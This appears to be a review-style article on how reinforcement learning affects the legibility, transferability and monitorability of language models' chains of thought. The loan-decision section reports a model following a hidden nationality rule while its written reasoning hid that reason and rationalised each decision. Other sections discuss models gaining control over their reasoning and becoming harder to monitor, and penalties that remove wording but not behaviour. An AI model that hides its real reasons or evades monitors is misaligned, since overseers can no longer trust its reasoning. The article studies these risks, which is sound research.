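The best-known early sign of private reasoning was R1-Zero's mixing of English and Chinese. DeepSeek-AI traced it to the base model, which had learned from text in many languages but mostly those two, and saw it most often when the training prompts were in several languages. A model that reads both languages loses nothing by switching halfway through an argument. A person who reads only English can't follow the result, though another bilingual model might follow it easily.

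For R1, the developers added the language reward, $R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words}}$, directly to the other rewards on both reasoning and other tasks. GRPO can give small differences in this reward a large effect. Suppose four outputs are all correct and properly formatted, so they get the same outcome reward. If two are entirely in English and two are 90% in English, the mean language reward is 0.95 and the standard deviation is 0.05. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. These are as large as the advantages in a group where half the answers are right and half are wrong. On questions that the model always gets right, the only other influence on training is the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

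R1 may have lost a little accuracy because switching languages had helped the model slightly, perhaps because some ideas are shorter in one language than in the other. Another possible reason is that any extra reward takes some of the training signal away from correctness. In either case, the developers gave up some accuracy to get a property that readers wanted and that the outcome reward had not produced. Language consistency is only one crude kind of legibility, though. The training run that produced R1-Zero's language mixing also led it to check its work in writing, so a single reward had made the text easier to follow in one respect while leaving it hard to read in another.

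### More agreement on medical calculations

Pal and colleagues directly tested whether outcome rewards make explanations work better or worse for new readers. They used GRPO to train each of two small models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on MedCalc-Bench, the set of medical calculations from their swapping experiments. They rewarded correct answers and did no supervised fine-tuning first. They then gave the chains of thought from before and after training to the same five readers they had used earlier, none of which was involved in the training.

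| Source of the text | Writer's own accuracy | Readers' average accuracy | Readers' consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B, before training | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, after training | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3B, before training | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3B, after training | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| No text | n/a | 0.29 | 0.25 |

The last row comes from the earlier experiments, in which the readers answered without reasoning. Training made readers of both models' explanations agree more often, but only Llama's readers became more accurate. Pal and colleagues conclude that consistency and transfer accuracy are separate properties.

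Llama's result is the stronger evidence for the favourable argument. Its explanations slightly lowered readers' accuracy before training, but afterwards raised it 15 points above the level without text. No writer in the swapping experiments did as well on this benchmark, although three of them were models of 20 or 32 billion parameters. The 3B model's explanations evidently contained much of what it had learned, in a form that other models could use.

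The DeepSeek model may have had little to pass on. Its own accuracy rose by 7 points, with an uncertainty of about 5 points based on the reported margins, which match the standard errors expected from 100 questions. Even after training, it was wrong on 82% of questions. Its readers did no better than they had with no text, so they were probably relying on their own knowledge for much of what they got right. Yet they now agreed with each other 39% of the time. Since their average accuracy was 29%, they must have agreed on wrong answers at least 10% of the time, compared with 11% for all agreement, right or wrong, before training.

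The consistency of 0.11 is oddly low. If five readers were each right 30% of the time, independently of one another, any two would both be right in 9% of comparisons. Real readers tend to succeed on the same easy questions, which is partly why they agreed 25% of the time without any text. For consistency to fall to 0.11 while accuracy stayed at 0.30, the untrained model's text must have led readers to different answers, or the measurement must have differed in some way. A rambling chain of thought could produce such disagreement if it contained several candidate numbers and each reader picked a different one.

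If so, much of the improvement was a return to the baseline, the consistency of readers given no text. The trained DeepSeek model ended 14 points above that baseline, which is half of the 28-point rise in the table. Llama's entire gain was above the baseline, because its consistency started there, at 0.25. Even the trained models' explanations produced less agreement than the 66% average that Pal and colleagues had found when readers shared an explanation.

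The experiment also can't separate the effect of better explanations from that of better answers. A model that learns the correct formula for kidney function will write it down, and readers who didn't know the formula will benefit even if the writing is no clearer. Comparing texts only on questions the model answered correctly both before and after training would isolate the effect of the explanation. A second control would train the same model on worked examples until it reached the same accuracy, to test whether reinforcement learning itself contributed anything.

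Training and testing on one benchmark further limits how far the findings generalise. MedCalc-Bench asks for a specific clinical value from a patient's notes, so a model could learn a standard routine of extracting the numbers and filling in a formula. Other models would easily continue such a routine, but that is little evidence of how the model that wrote it would explain a proof or a legal judgement. Some of the benchmark's answers were also wrong. Pal and colleagues repeated their consistency measurements on a corrected version and found the same trends, but wrong answers can do more damage in RLVR than in measurement, because training may then reward faulty reasoning.

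### A decline late in training

Lee and colleagues found a less favourable pattern in their baseline, an ordinary RLVR run. Their own method adds a reward for reasoning that another model can finish. For the baseline, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO for 150 steps on about 3,000 of the harder problems in MATH, a collection of competition-style mathematics problems, and tested it on 500 others. To measure transfer, they kept the first 70% of each chain of thought and had a smaller model with fixed weights, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, continue from there.

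The writer's average accuracy rose from 71.0% to 76.2% over training, reaching 74.5% by step 40 and 76.2% by step 100. Late in training, the reader's accuracy fell clearly while the writer's stayed about the same. When the researchers sampled 64 answers per problem and took the most common one, the trained writer got 82.2% right, slightly below the untrained writer's 82.6%.

Lee and colleagues interpret this as a shift towards fragile, idiosyncratic reasoning that works for the writer but not for others. They also print a trained model's solution to a double-sum problem, which reaches the right answer despite an inconsistency. The solution replaces $j+k$ with $n$, then once writes $j+k$ again in a sum that no longer includes $k$. The example adds little, because the next expression is correct and a competent reader would hardly notice the slip.

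The same figures also fit another interpretation. Early in training, the writer may be less committed to its mistakes, so a reader who takes over at 70% can sometimes correct them. If training makes the writer more committed to its approach, its wrong prefixes will be harder to rescue, and transfer will fall even if correct explanations stay just as clear. The range of answers gives this some support, since the share of problems with at least one correct answer among 64 samples fell from 95.2% before training to 92.2% after it. Measuring transfer separately for prefixes of correct and incorrect solutions would show which interpretation is right.

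The choice of reader also matters. The 3B model belongs to the same family as the writer, so their styles were probably similar before training. This similarity may have made the writer's early text easier for the 3B model than for an unrelated model, an advantage that would have shrunk as training changed the writer's style. With only one reader, it is impossible to tell whether the text became harder for models in general or only less like what the 3B model would have written.

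### Task, length of training or metric

The two experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Pal and colleagues found a consistent improvement in agreement among readers, which Lee and colleagues did not measure. Both teams measured readers' accuracy. It improved with one of Pal and colleagues' models and stayed level with the other, but fell towards the end with Lee and colleagues' model.

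Part of the difference may come from how much of the text each test shows the reader. Pal and colleagues' readers get everything except the stated answer, so they may have only a calculation to finish. Lee and colleagues' reader has to supply the last 30%. Because the cut is a fixed share of the text, the result also depends on where in the text the writer solves the problem. If training led the writer to spend more words on setup and solve the problem nearer the end, the reader would have more left to do, even if every sentence was as clear as before. Lee and colleagues also tried cuts at 30%, 50% and 90%. Ordinary RLVR fell increasingly behind their own method at every cut, so its weakness relative to that method is not limited to one cut-off.

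The task and the length of training seem to be the better explanation, though their effects are hard to separate. Llama initially answered 12% of the medical questions correctly and had a lot to learn that its readers didn't know. Qwen initially answered 71% of the mathematics problems correctly and stopped improving well before training ended. Once a model answers most questions correctly every time, the outcome reward changes it only through the few questions that are hard or that it answers inconsistently. The outcome reward doesn't keep the writing on the other questions from drifting, and the penalty for departing from the reference model limits that drift only weakly.

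This suggests that transfer rises while the writer is learning things that others can use, then levels off or declines as the writer's accuracy stops improving. That is a guess from two experiments that used different models, readers and tasks. Pal and colleagues compared only the start and end of training, so they would have missed a peak in between. Testing the guess would require taking both measures at regular intervals on both tasks and continuing training well after accuracy levels off.

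### A rule that the model learned but did not state

In both experiments, the writer had calculations to do. *Do models say what they learn?* instead studies a decision so simple that a model can make it without written reasoning. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct descriptions of applicants for a $5,000 loan, including their age, sex, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses. They told the model to judge whether each applicant was likely to repay, and to write its reasoning before recommending approval or rejection.

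The labels followed another rule, approving every Canadian and rejecting every American. Training used GRPO with a reward of up to 2 for the correct recommendation and up to 0.5 each for the right format and for giving a valid answer. No part of the reward depended on the content of the reasoning. After about 150 steps the model had learned the rule, which it followed for about 99.5% of 2,000 new applicants.

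The model's responses never gave nationality as a reason. The words "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of them, compared with 42.8% before training, but usually only in the summary of the application. Instead, the reasons changed to suit the decision. In one pair of applications that differed only in nationality, a 65-year-old man spent $1,090 a year more than he earned. The response for the Canadian called the shortfall a minor concern, while the one for the American called it a sign of financial strain and added that a man of his age might soon retire.

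The researchers also tested whether the written reasoning affected the decision. They took 1,200 responses whose reasoning did not mention nationality, changed the nationality in the application, kept the reasoning the same and had the model decide again. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, so the model did use its written reasoning. Nationality influenced the tone of the reasoning, and the tone largely determined the recommendation.

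A commenter on the write-up objected that this dependence is only weak. The model may have made its decision before writing anything and used the text as a convenient record, which it would learn to ignore if the text became unreliable. The researchers agreed that the model was using its text as a reliable store, but said they were interested in what it learns naturally. On either view, the favourable argument has a gap, because a chain of thought can help the model reach the rewarded answer without containing the reason for that answer.

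Tests with new readers can miss this problem. Another model given the Canadian applicant's reasoning would probably recommend approval, so the explanation would count as effective. But a reader who had seen a hundred such explanations might still not know that nationality decided every case. Pal and colleagues hoped that explanations could reveal patterns that people don't know about, but these explanations leave out the one pattern worth knowing. A better test would ask readers to predict the writer's decision on a new applicant, much as Hong and Roth had a model predict another model's answers to follow-up questions.

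The researchers repeated the experiment with rules based on sex, age, education, occupation and net income. The model learned nearly all of them, and the rate at which it gave the relevant attribute as a reason changed only modestly. That reason became more common if it had tended to accompany correct answers before training, and rarer if it had tended to accompany wrong ones. Abdulsalam and colleagues' expression for the pressure on a feature predicts this pattern. The expression is zero for a feature that never appears, because a model that never gives nationality as a reason can't be rewarded for doing so, however well the rule works.

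Even a stated reason could be misleading. When the hidden rule was to approve people who spent more than they earned, the model often discussed net income. It described a surplus of $90 as too small to support more debt and a deficit of $940 as nothing to worry about. GPT-4o-mini, which judged the responses one at a time, counted such explanations as giving the real reason. Only a comparison across applicants reveals that the model favored those who spent more than they earned.

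The experiment used one medium-sized chat model, and its earlier training may have made it less likely to openly judge people by nationality or sex. The instructions to assess repayment also gave it another reason to cite for its decisions. A model trained from scratch to reason, or one told only to maximise its score, might produce franker explanations. The loan model could also apply its rules without intermediate steps, so the results are weak evidence about strategies that a model can carry out only in writing. The coding models in Baker and colleagues' work did need written steps, which would explain why they described what they were doing and the loan model did not.

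Developers can't reliably fix this by penalising unwanted reasoning, because a direct penalty can remove the wording without changing the behaviour. This happened in a small Google training run, according to a safety report that *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes.

### Control over the chain of thought

Reinforcement learning also affects controllability, which is a model's ability to follow instructions about its chain of thought, such as not using the word "triangle" while working through a geometry problem. Researchers who monitor models worry about controllability because a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also shape it to mislead an observer.

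Earlier results from OpenAI were reassuring. In December 2025, it reported that reinforcement learning at the scale of its leading models at the time did not appear to make them meaningfully harder to monitor. In March 2026, it found that reasoning models had difficulty controlling their chains of thought, even when told that someone was monitoring them. Control increased with model size but decreased with longer reasoning and more post-training.

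A newer study that OpenAI published in November, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), found that reinforcement learning can instead increase this control. According to the summary in *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training*, control rose during reinforcement learning in OpenAI's Astra-class models, and models fine-tuned on chains of thought from a more controllable teacher also became more controllable. Distillation could therefore spread the ability to models that never went through the teacher's reinforcement learning.

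A model's greater control over its reasoning weakens the assumption that the text looks as it does because the model needs it that way to get the answer. It doesn't mean that the model's ordinary explanations have become worse for new readers. It could even help them, since a model that can follow instructions about its reasoning might be able to write for a beginner or avoid private shorthand when asked. But the *Controllable Chains of Thought* experiments give some reason for concern. Models trained to adopt apparently harmless personas became harder to monitor, although nothing in their training had taught them to conceal anything or evade a monitor.

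Wang and colleagues also measured how well models can reason without writing a chain of thought. This ability was stronger in models whose base versions predicted text better, and some changes in architecture also improved it. The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect more intelligent models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

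For outcome rewards, the second measure may matter more. The favourable argument holds only while the model has to write out its steps. As models can do more of a calculation internally, more problems will resemble the loan decisions, where the correct answer did not depend on writing down the real reason. An outcome reward could then keep improving the answers while having less and less influence on whether the text explains them.

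## Accuracy, brevity and usefulness to weaker readers in released models

If outcome rewards can improve answers without improving the text, the most accurate models may not write the most useful reasoning. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) compares 12 released open models by how well much weaker models can use their chains of thought. Weak readers matter because the models that monitor a chain of thought, or learn from it, are often much smaller than the model that wrote it.

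The researchers collected 84,396 chains of thought, about 7,000 from each writer. The questions came from MATH, GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and the logic problems of the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The main readers were Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-1B. Unaided, each solved about a fifth of the MATH problems and did roughly as well as guessing on the two multiple-choice sets.

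### First-order and second-order transfer utility

Transfer utility measures how soon, and how reliably, a chain of thought lets a weak reader finish the problem. The researchers kept the chains that had led to a correct answer and made prefixes by cutting each chain after every third sentence. A reader received the question and one prefix, then continued the prefix as if it were its own response, for up to 1,024 tokens. If the reader hadn't given an answer by then, the researchers added a cue that forced one. The study used about 6.4 million continuations in total.

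First-order transfer utility is the reader's average accuracy over all prefix lengths. The researchers divide the text into $B = 50$ equal bins, each covering 2% of its length, and average the results within each bin and then across bins:

$$U_1 = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \bar{a}_b$$

Here $\bar{a}_b$ is the reader's accuracy on prefixes that end in bin $b$. A text scores highly if readers can continue from an early prefix and still reach the right answer.

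Second-order transfer utility describes how the moments of first success are spread out. For each chain, the researchers record the bin in which the reader first answers correctly. If $p_b$ is the share of a writer's chains whose first success falls in bin $b$, the score is the Shannon entropy of those shares:

$$U_2 = -\sum_{b=1}^{B} p_b \log p_b$$

Entropy is zero if every first success falls in the same bin and highest if they are spread evenly over all of them.

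Suppose three writers solve the same four problems. Each text is cut into five prefixes, and a reader that succeeds with one prefix also succeeds with every longer prefix of that text. The first writer builds up each solution gradually. The second states the answer in the first line and then adds padding. The third gives nothing useful until the last line.

| Writer | Prefix where the reader first succeeds, by problem | First-order utility | Second-order utility |
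|---|---|---|---|
| Builds up gradually | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.70 | 2 bits |
| Answer in the first line | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0 bits |
| Everything in the last line | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.20 | 0 bits |

The second writer gets a perfect first-order score without explaining anything, but its second-order score is zero. Roytburg and colleagues therefore suggest using the second-order score to check for cheating if developers ever train on the first-order score. The third writer also has a second-order score of zero, so that score is informative only alongside the first-order score.

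The second-order score also has a strong negative correlation with length (−0.91), probably partly because of how the score is calculated. In a 200-sentence text, the first prefix ends 1.5% of the way through, so every problem the reader could have solved anyway counts as a first success in the first bin. The first prefix ends at 25% in a 12-sentence text and at 30% in a 10-sentence text. Short texts of varying length therefore spread their first successes over more bins, regardless of how good their explanations are.

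### The most accurate writer came eleventh

The table shows each writer's average over the three datasets, in order of accuracy. The last column leaves out prefixes in which the correct answer had already appeared.

| Writer | Accuracy (%) | Length (tokens) | First-order utility (%) | Without leaked answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81 | 1,500 | 43.0 | 38.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76 | 2,100 | 43.6 | 39.1 |
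| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70 | 4,300 | 61.2 | 44.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70 | 4,800 | 56.9 | 52.6 |
| R1-Distill-32B | 68 | 3,100 | 43.3 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64 | 3,700 | 47.8 | 45.7 |
| Magistral-Small | 62 | 1,000 | 41.8 | 40.7 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58 | 5,700 | 60.3 | 57.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57 | 3,400 | 48.0 | 45.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53 | 700 | 44.0 | 41.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 51 | 3,800 | 52.5 | 50.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49 | 700 | 45.1 | 43.6 |

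GPT-OSS-120B gave the most correct answers, but its text was the second least useful to the weak readers, ahead of only Magistral-Small's. OpenReasoning-32B and QwQ-32B were far less accurate than GPT-OSS-120B but ranked second and fourth in usefulness. Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third in accuracy and first in usefulness, so a model can do well on both.

Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and first-order utility, with a 95% interval from −0.42 to −0.36. The interval comes from resampling the chains of thought, not the models, so although narrow, it doesn't measure how much the correlation would change with a different dozen models.

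The correlation also exaggerates the trade-off between models because it pools 36 results, one for each model on each dataset. The models averaged 83% accuracy on MATH and 50% on GPQA, but their average utility was 45% on MATH and 55% on GPQA. This difference between datasets alone produces a negative correlation, even if accurate models write no worse than others. Within each dataset, the correlation recalculated from the published scores is −0.25 on MATH, −0.13 on GPQA and −0.06 on the LSAT. With 12 models, chance could easily produce correlations that small.

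Two features of the study's design may push the correlation further down. First, the researchers limited each output to 8,192 tokens, which penalises models that write at length. OpenReasoning-32B averaged 6,816 tokens on GPQA and got only 29% right, probably in part because it often reached the limit. Second, utility is measured only on correct solutions, so a less accurate writer may be judged on easier problems, which weak readers are also more likely to finish. The study is therefore good evidence that high accuracy does not guarantee useful text, but it only weakly supports the claim that high accuracy makes text less useful.

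### Length and leaked answers

Length predicts utility much better. Writers with longer chains of thought usually helped weak readers more. The pooled correlation between length and utility is +0.68, and it holds within each dataset, at +0.83 on MATH and GPQA and +0.69 on the LSAT.

To find out how much of the utility ranking was due to length alone, the researchers removed the part of each utility score that length could predict and ranked the models again. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.73 with the original across all 36 results, but only 0.41 within MATH and 0.44 within GPQA. On those two datasets, the utility ranking therefore adds little to a ranking by length.

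Models that write equally long texts can differ in how much they help weaker readers. On MATH, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 581 tokens and Gemma-3-12B 593, but with leaked answers excluded, readers scored 29.9% with GPT-OSS's text and 37.4% with Gemma's. Something other than length made Gemma's text easier to continue, perhaps that it skips fewer routine steps. A larger gap, between QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-32B, is harder to interpret. Both wrote about 1,300 tokens on MATH, and readers scored 52.8% with QwQ's text and 40.6% with R1-Distill's. But QwQ solved only 40% of the problems, while every other model solved at least 79%, so its text may have been judged on easier problems.

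Excluding text that reveals the answer changes the top of the ranking. The researchers searched the MATH texts for the correct answer with fixed patterns, and used a small language model to find where the writer settled on an option in the GPQA and LSAT texts. The answer typically first appeared almost 90% of the way through. When they dropped every prefix that contained it, most models kept roughly the same rank on MATH and the LSAT, but Kimi-K2-Thinking fell from first to sixth on MATH, from second to ninth on GPQA and from first to fourth on the LSAT. Much of its lead came from readers who could already see the answer. Kimi's text is repetitive (27% of its sentences on MATH nearly duplicate earlier ones), so it may often state a result early and then go over it again.

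DeepSeek-R1 is therefore the better counterexample to a trade-off. It was almost as accurate as Kimi and stayed in the top three on every dataset without leaked answers. GPT-OSS-120B fell to last place overall, so leakage can't explain its poor result. The detectors were imperfect, and the one for MATH missed about a quarter of the stated answers in hand-labelled sentences. A ranking based only on the first half of each text, where leaks are less common, had a correlation of 0.93 with the full ranking.

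The ranking doesn't depend much on the readers being so weak. The writers ranked in nearly the same order with Llama-3.3-70B as the reader as with Phi-3-Mini (a correlation of 0.92), even though Llama's unaided accuracy on a set of MATH problems was 53 percentage points higher than the small readers' average. Sharing a model family with the reader had some effect. When Qwen2.5-14B replaced Phi-3-Mini as the reader, scores on MATH rose by 33 points for writers built on Qwen models and by 24 points for the rest. This supports the suspicion that the Qwen writer's explanations in Lee and colleagues' study were unusually easy for their Qwen reader to follow.

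The researchers also gave readers chains of thought that ended in a wrong answer. Readers did about 33 points worse with these, but the writers whose correct solutions had helped most also tended to do the least damage when they were wrong. This is some evidence that high utility doesn't come merely from leading readers to copy, because a reader that only copied would have done worst with the wrong solutions of the most useful writers.

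### Spotting wrong solutions

A chain of thought that is easy to continue might also be easy to check. To test this, Roytburg and colleagues asked three weak models, Phi-3-Mini, Llama-3.2-1B and OLMo-3-7B, whether complete solutions by 11 of the writers were correct. Some of the wrong solutions were the writers' own failed attempts at problems that most of the writers got wrong. For the others, Gemini 2.5 Pro inserted a mistake into a correct solution and carried it through to a wrong answer, changing little else.

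On MATH, utility was a good predictor of precision, the share of solutions flagged by the monitor that were wrong. With Phi-3-Mini as monitor, the correlation was 0.90 for planted errors and 0.87 for natural ones. Controlling for length reduced these to 0.84 and 0.48. For the other two monitors, the correlations ranged from 0.53 to 0.73. High precision means few false alarms, so the main benefit of more usable text was that weak monitors were less likely to reject correct work.

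The results were less clear on whether monitors caught more errors in the more usable texts. Phi-3-Mini did on MATH, but Llama-3.2-1B caught fewer planted errors in them. Llama was a poor monitor in general, and it did worse than chance on planted errors. Testing Phi-3-Mini only on planted errors would have hidden most of the difference between GPT-OSS-120B's solutions and DeepSeek-R1's. It caught 35% of the natural errors in GPT-OSS-120B's solutions and 81% of those in R1's, but for planted errors the figures were 77% and 83%.

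The LSAT results were mixed. Phi-3-Mini's precision on planted errors rose with utility even after controlling for length, but the share of planted errors it caught did not, and the other monitors showed no clear benefit. On GPQA, where all three monitors performed close to chance, the correlation between utility and Phi-3-Mini's precision on planted errors fell from 0.77 to −0.09 once length was controlled for. A reader can recheck a line of algebra from what is on the page, but needs to know some chemistry to doubt a false claim about a reaction, and a complete, orderly explanation doesn't supply that knowledge.

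These are correlations across 11 models, so training a writer to score higher on transfer utility might not make that writer easier to monitor. The GPQA result suggests that such training would help least on questions where the monitor lacks the relevant facts.

### What reward models respond to

Some training pipelines add scores from a learned reward model to the reward for correct answers, and developers might expect these scores to favour clear reasoning. Roytburg and colleagues scored the chains of thought with two general reward models, one from the Allen Institute for AI and one from Skywork, and with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model that scores individual steps. For a fair comparison, they separately analysed 1,761 problems that all 12 writers had solved.

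On those problems, all three scores were almost uncorrelated with first-order utility, with correlations of −0.09 and −0.08 for the general reward models and −0.05 for the process reward model. Over all problems, the two general models' scores had weak negative correlations with utility (−0.30 and −0.26), which seem to have come from differences in accuracy.

The second-order results complicate the paper's conclusion that reward models do not account for legibility. On the shared problems, Skywork's scores correlated with second-order utility at +0.44, and the Allen Institute's at +0.20. Second-order utility is highest for short texts, so a plausible explanation is that these reward models give shorter texts higher scores.

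A developer who adds such a score to an outcome reward therefore has no reason to expect the chain of thought to become more useful to weaker models, and may get shorter text that helps those models less. The data can't show how strong that effect would be, because they describe text from existing models that weren't optimised against these particular scores, and a model under training might find other ways to raise those scores. Reward models also usually learn from comparisons of complete answers, so chains of thought may be unfamiliar to them.

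### Pressure to write less

Reinforcement learning tends to lengthen chains of thought, and developers want to shorten them because each token adds expense and delay. Shortening them can also improve accuracy. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* compared several ways of controlling length on mathematics and coding tasks and found that accuracy peaked at an intermediate length. Leading developers use this kind of control; DeepSeek, for example, trained V4's specialist models under different length penalties.

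OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* lists length penalties among the reasons to expect chains of thought to become less informative, because they encourage a model to compress its reasoning. The twelve-model comparison makes it plausible that such compression would make reasoning less informative to weak readers. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) found a similar pattern with GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model whose reasoning is highly compressed. Strong readers could use that reasoning almost fully and weaker readers less so, but the paper's comparison did not isolate compression as the cause.

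A controlled experiment is better evidence of what a penalty does. *Side effects of length penalty in RL*, a write-up of work by Luc Feron and a co-author, describes training two small models on mathematics problems with GRPO and the reward

$$R = c \times \left(1 - \alpha\, S(z)\right), \qquad z = \frac{\text{length} - \mu}{s}$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of length among the correct outputs for the same question, and $S$ is a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. At $\alpha = 0.4$, a correct output of average length gets 0.80. One that is a standard deviation shorter gets 0.89, and one that is a standard deviation longer gets 0.71. All of them beat a wrong answer, so the model has no incentive to be brief at the expense of correctness. But among correct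 outputs, the reward now favours whichever one leaves out the most.

The researchers then tested faithfulness with multiple-choice questions that contained a hint, such as a professor's opinion about the answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, a language model judged whether the chain of thought gave the hint as a reason. This became more common as the penalty shortened the model's reasoning, and the researchers estimate that about 59% of the increase remained after they accounted for response length. An earlier paper, *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, had found the opposite, but it only searched for words such as "professor". That search would count a response that contains "the professor says B, but I should decide for myself" and then chooses B, even though the response doesn't give the hint as a reason.

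This result makes it harder to argue that penalties generally lead models to hide their reasons. The researchers did not give the shortened text to other readers, so the result doesn't show whether they could use it. "The professor says B, so B" is faithful and very short, but it gives a reader no way to work out the answer. When asked to count the spelling mistakes in a long text, one of the models originally checked every word and was right 94% of the time. After training with the penalty, it sometimes judged whole paragraphs at once, and its accuracy fell to 84%. Readers would also have had less detail to help them check the count.

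It is therefore still unknown whether length penalties make reasoning less useful to other models. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model, one with the penalty and one without, and giving their reasoning to the same readers.

### Illegible text and faulty hosting

In extreme cases, a chain of thought might become unreadable to anyone but the model that wrote it. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) appeared to find this in DeepSeek-R1. R1 answered 100 GPQA questions three times each, without seeing the answer options, and GPT-4o graded each chain of thought, giving higher scores to less legible text. The average score was 4.30, and some chains were complete gibberish.

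In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist ran the same code with a different company hosting the model. The average illegibility score fell to 2.28, and the share of chains scoring 7 or more fell from 20.3% to zero. R1's accuracy rose from 36.6% to 40.5%. On the questions that had produced the worst gibberish, the share of wrong answers fell from 78% to 48%. If the gibberish had been an efficient private language, the model should have done worse without it. It is more likely that the first company had set the model up badly.

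Jose agreed that faulty set-ups had contaminated the results and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. Jose also passed on a criticism that the grader had scored some legible chains too high because they were hard to follow. Jose's point that illegible reasoning can be worse for the model than legible reasoning but better than none still holds after the correction. In that case, a model might keep using text that nobody can monitor.

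The correction also fits the transfer results. Roytburg and colleagues ran R1 through a third company, and its text helped two very small models more than text from nine other writers did.

### Why released models cannot identify the cause

Any comparison of finished models calls for caution, because even the company that runs a model can change how it writes, as Jose experienced. Training introduces many more differences. GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi-K2-Thinking differ in developer, size, architecture and training data, and the length of either model's output may have been controlled in some way. Wang and colleagues found that pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and text written by other models all affected their two proxies for monitorability. Any of these factors could also affect how useful a chain of thought is to a weaker model.

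Differences between even similar models have several possible explanations. QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-32B are both Qwen-based and the same size, but QwQ scored about nine points higher on first-order utility. R1-Distill was trained on R1's text, yet it ranked tenth and R1 third. Perhaps a model can copy R1's style without the details that help a reader, or the gap may exist because the researchers tested a later version of R1. Reinforcement learning might have improved QwQ's text, but so might its other training data, and QwQ's low accuracy on MATH makes its score hard to trust.

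Measuring transfer utility on successive checkpoints from a single training run would remove most of these differences, provided the comparison covered only problems that every checkpoint had solved.

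## Rewarding reasoning that another model can finish

Lee and colleagues had seen transfer decline late in ordinary RLVR. To try to prevent this, they used the prefix test as a training signal in a method called reinforcement learning with transferable reward (RLTR). The writer earns most of its reward when another model can continue its unfinished solution to the right answer.

### How the transfer reward works

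For each training question:

1. The writer produces several complete solutions (eight in the main experiment), and a program checks each final answer.
2. The program cuts each solution at a random point between 30% and 90% of its length and discards the rest.
3. A reader with fixed weights gets the question and the prefix, and continues to a final answer. It has one attempt.
4. The writer receives a transfer reward of 1 if the reader's answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

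The total reward is

$$R = a\,R_{\text{answer}} + R_{\text{format}} + t\,R_{\text{transfer}}$$

where $R_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 if the writer's own answer is correct and $R_{\text{format}}$ rewards a properly laid out response. Ordinary RLVR has $a = 1$ and $t = 0$. Lee and colleagues' main setting is $a = 0.1$ and $t = 1$, so the reader's answer counts ten times as much as the writer's.

GRPO then compares the solutions to each question as usual. In this example group of four, which leaves out the format term, the mean reward is 0.55 and the standard deviation is about 0.50.

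| Output | Writer's answer | Reader's answer | Reward | Advantage | Advantage with an outcome reward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | Right | 1.1 | +1.09 | +1 |
| B | Right | Wrong | 0.1 | −0.90 | +1 |
| C | Wrong | Right | 1.0 | +0.90 | −1 |
| D | Wrong | Wrong | 0 | −1.09 | −1 |

Training makes output C more likely and output B less likely, although B is the correct solution. This makes sense if C's setup is good and its error comes in the last few lines. An outcome reward would penalize all of C for the bad ending, while the transfer reward tests the beginning separately.

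But GRPO gives every token in an output the same advantage, so C's faulty ending also gets +0.90, even though the reader never saw it. Applying the transfer part of the reward only to the text before the cut would avoid this. The problem is worse if C's mistake came before the cut and the reader corrected it, because the writer is then rewarded for reasoning that another model had to repair. This will happen more often with readers that are better at repairs.

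B's penalty may also be undeserved. If a reader succeeds from a given prefix 60% of the time, two identical copies of that prefix will get different rewards 48% of the time. An early cut also leaves the reader more work than a late one. This noise should average out over a long training run, but any single judgement of an explanation is unreliable.

Although the writer's own answer has a weight of only 0.1, it determines the advantages whenever the reader does equally well with every prefix. Suppose the reader succeeds with all four prefixes but only two of the writer's own answers are right. The rewards are 1.1, 1.1, 1.0 and 1.0, which GRPO scales to advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1.

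The transfer reward has an advantage over RLVR when all of the writer's answers are correct. An outcome reward gives no signal in that case, but the transfer reward can still favour the solutions that the reader could finish. Because GRPO compares outputs within a group, it also partly controls for the reader's own ability. If the reader can solve a question without help, it will probably succeed with every prefix, so no output will be rewarded over the others.

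### Small gains in accuracy, larger gains in agreement

The main experiment trained the same Qwen2.5-7B writer on the same 3,000 MATH problems as the RLVR baseline, but added Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as the reader. Lee and colleagues also trained a Llama writer with a smaller Llama reader. The table shows the percentage of 500 test problems that each writer solved by itself, using either a single sampled answer or the most common answer among 4, 16 or 64 samples.

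| Writer | Measure | Before training | After RLVR | After RLTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Single answer | 71.0 | 76.2 | 77.0 |
| | Vote of 4 | 78.0 | 78.2 | 79.0 |
| | Vote of 16 | 81.2 | 80.2 | 83.8 |
| | Vote of 64 | 82.6 | 82.2 | 84.2 |
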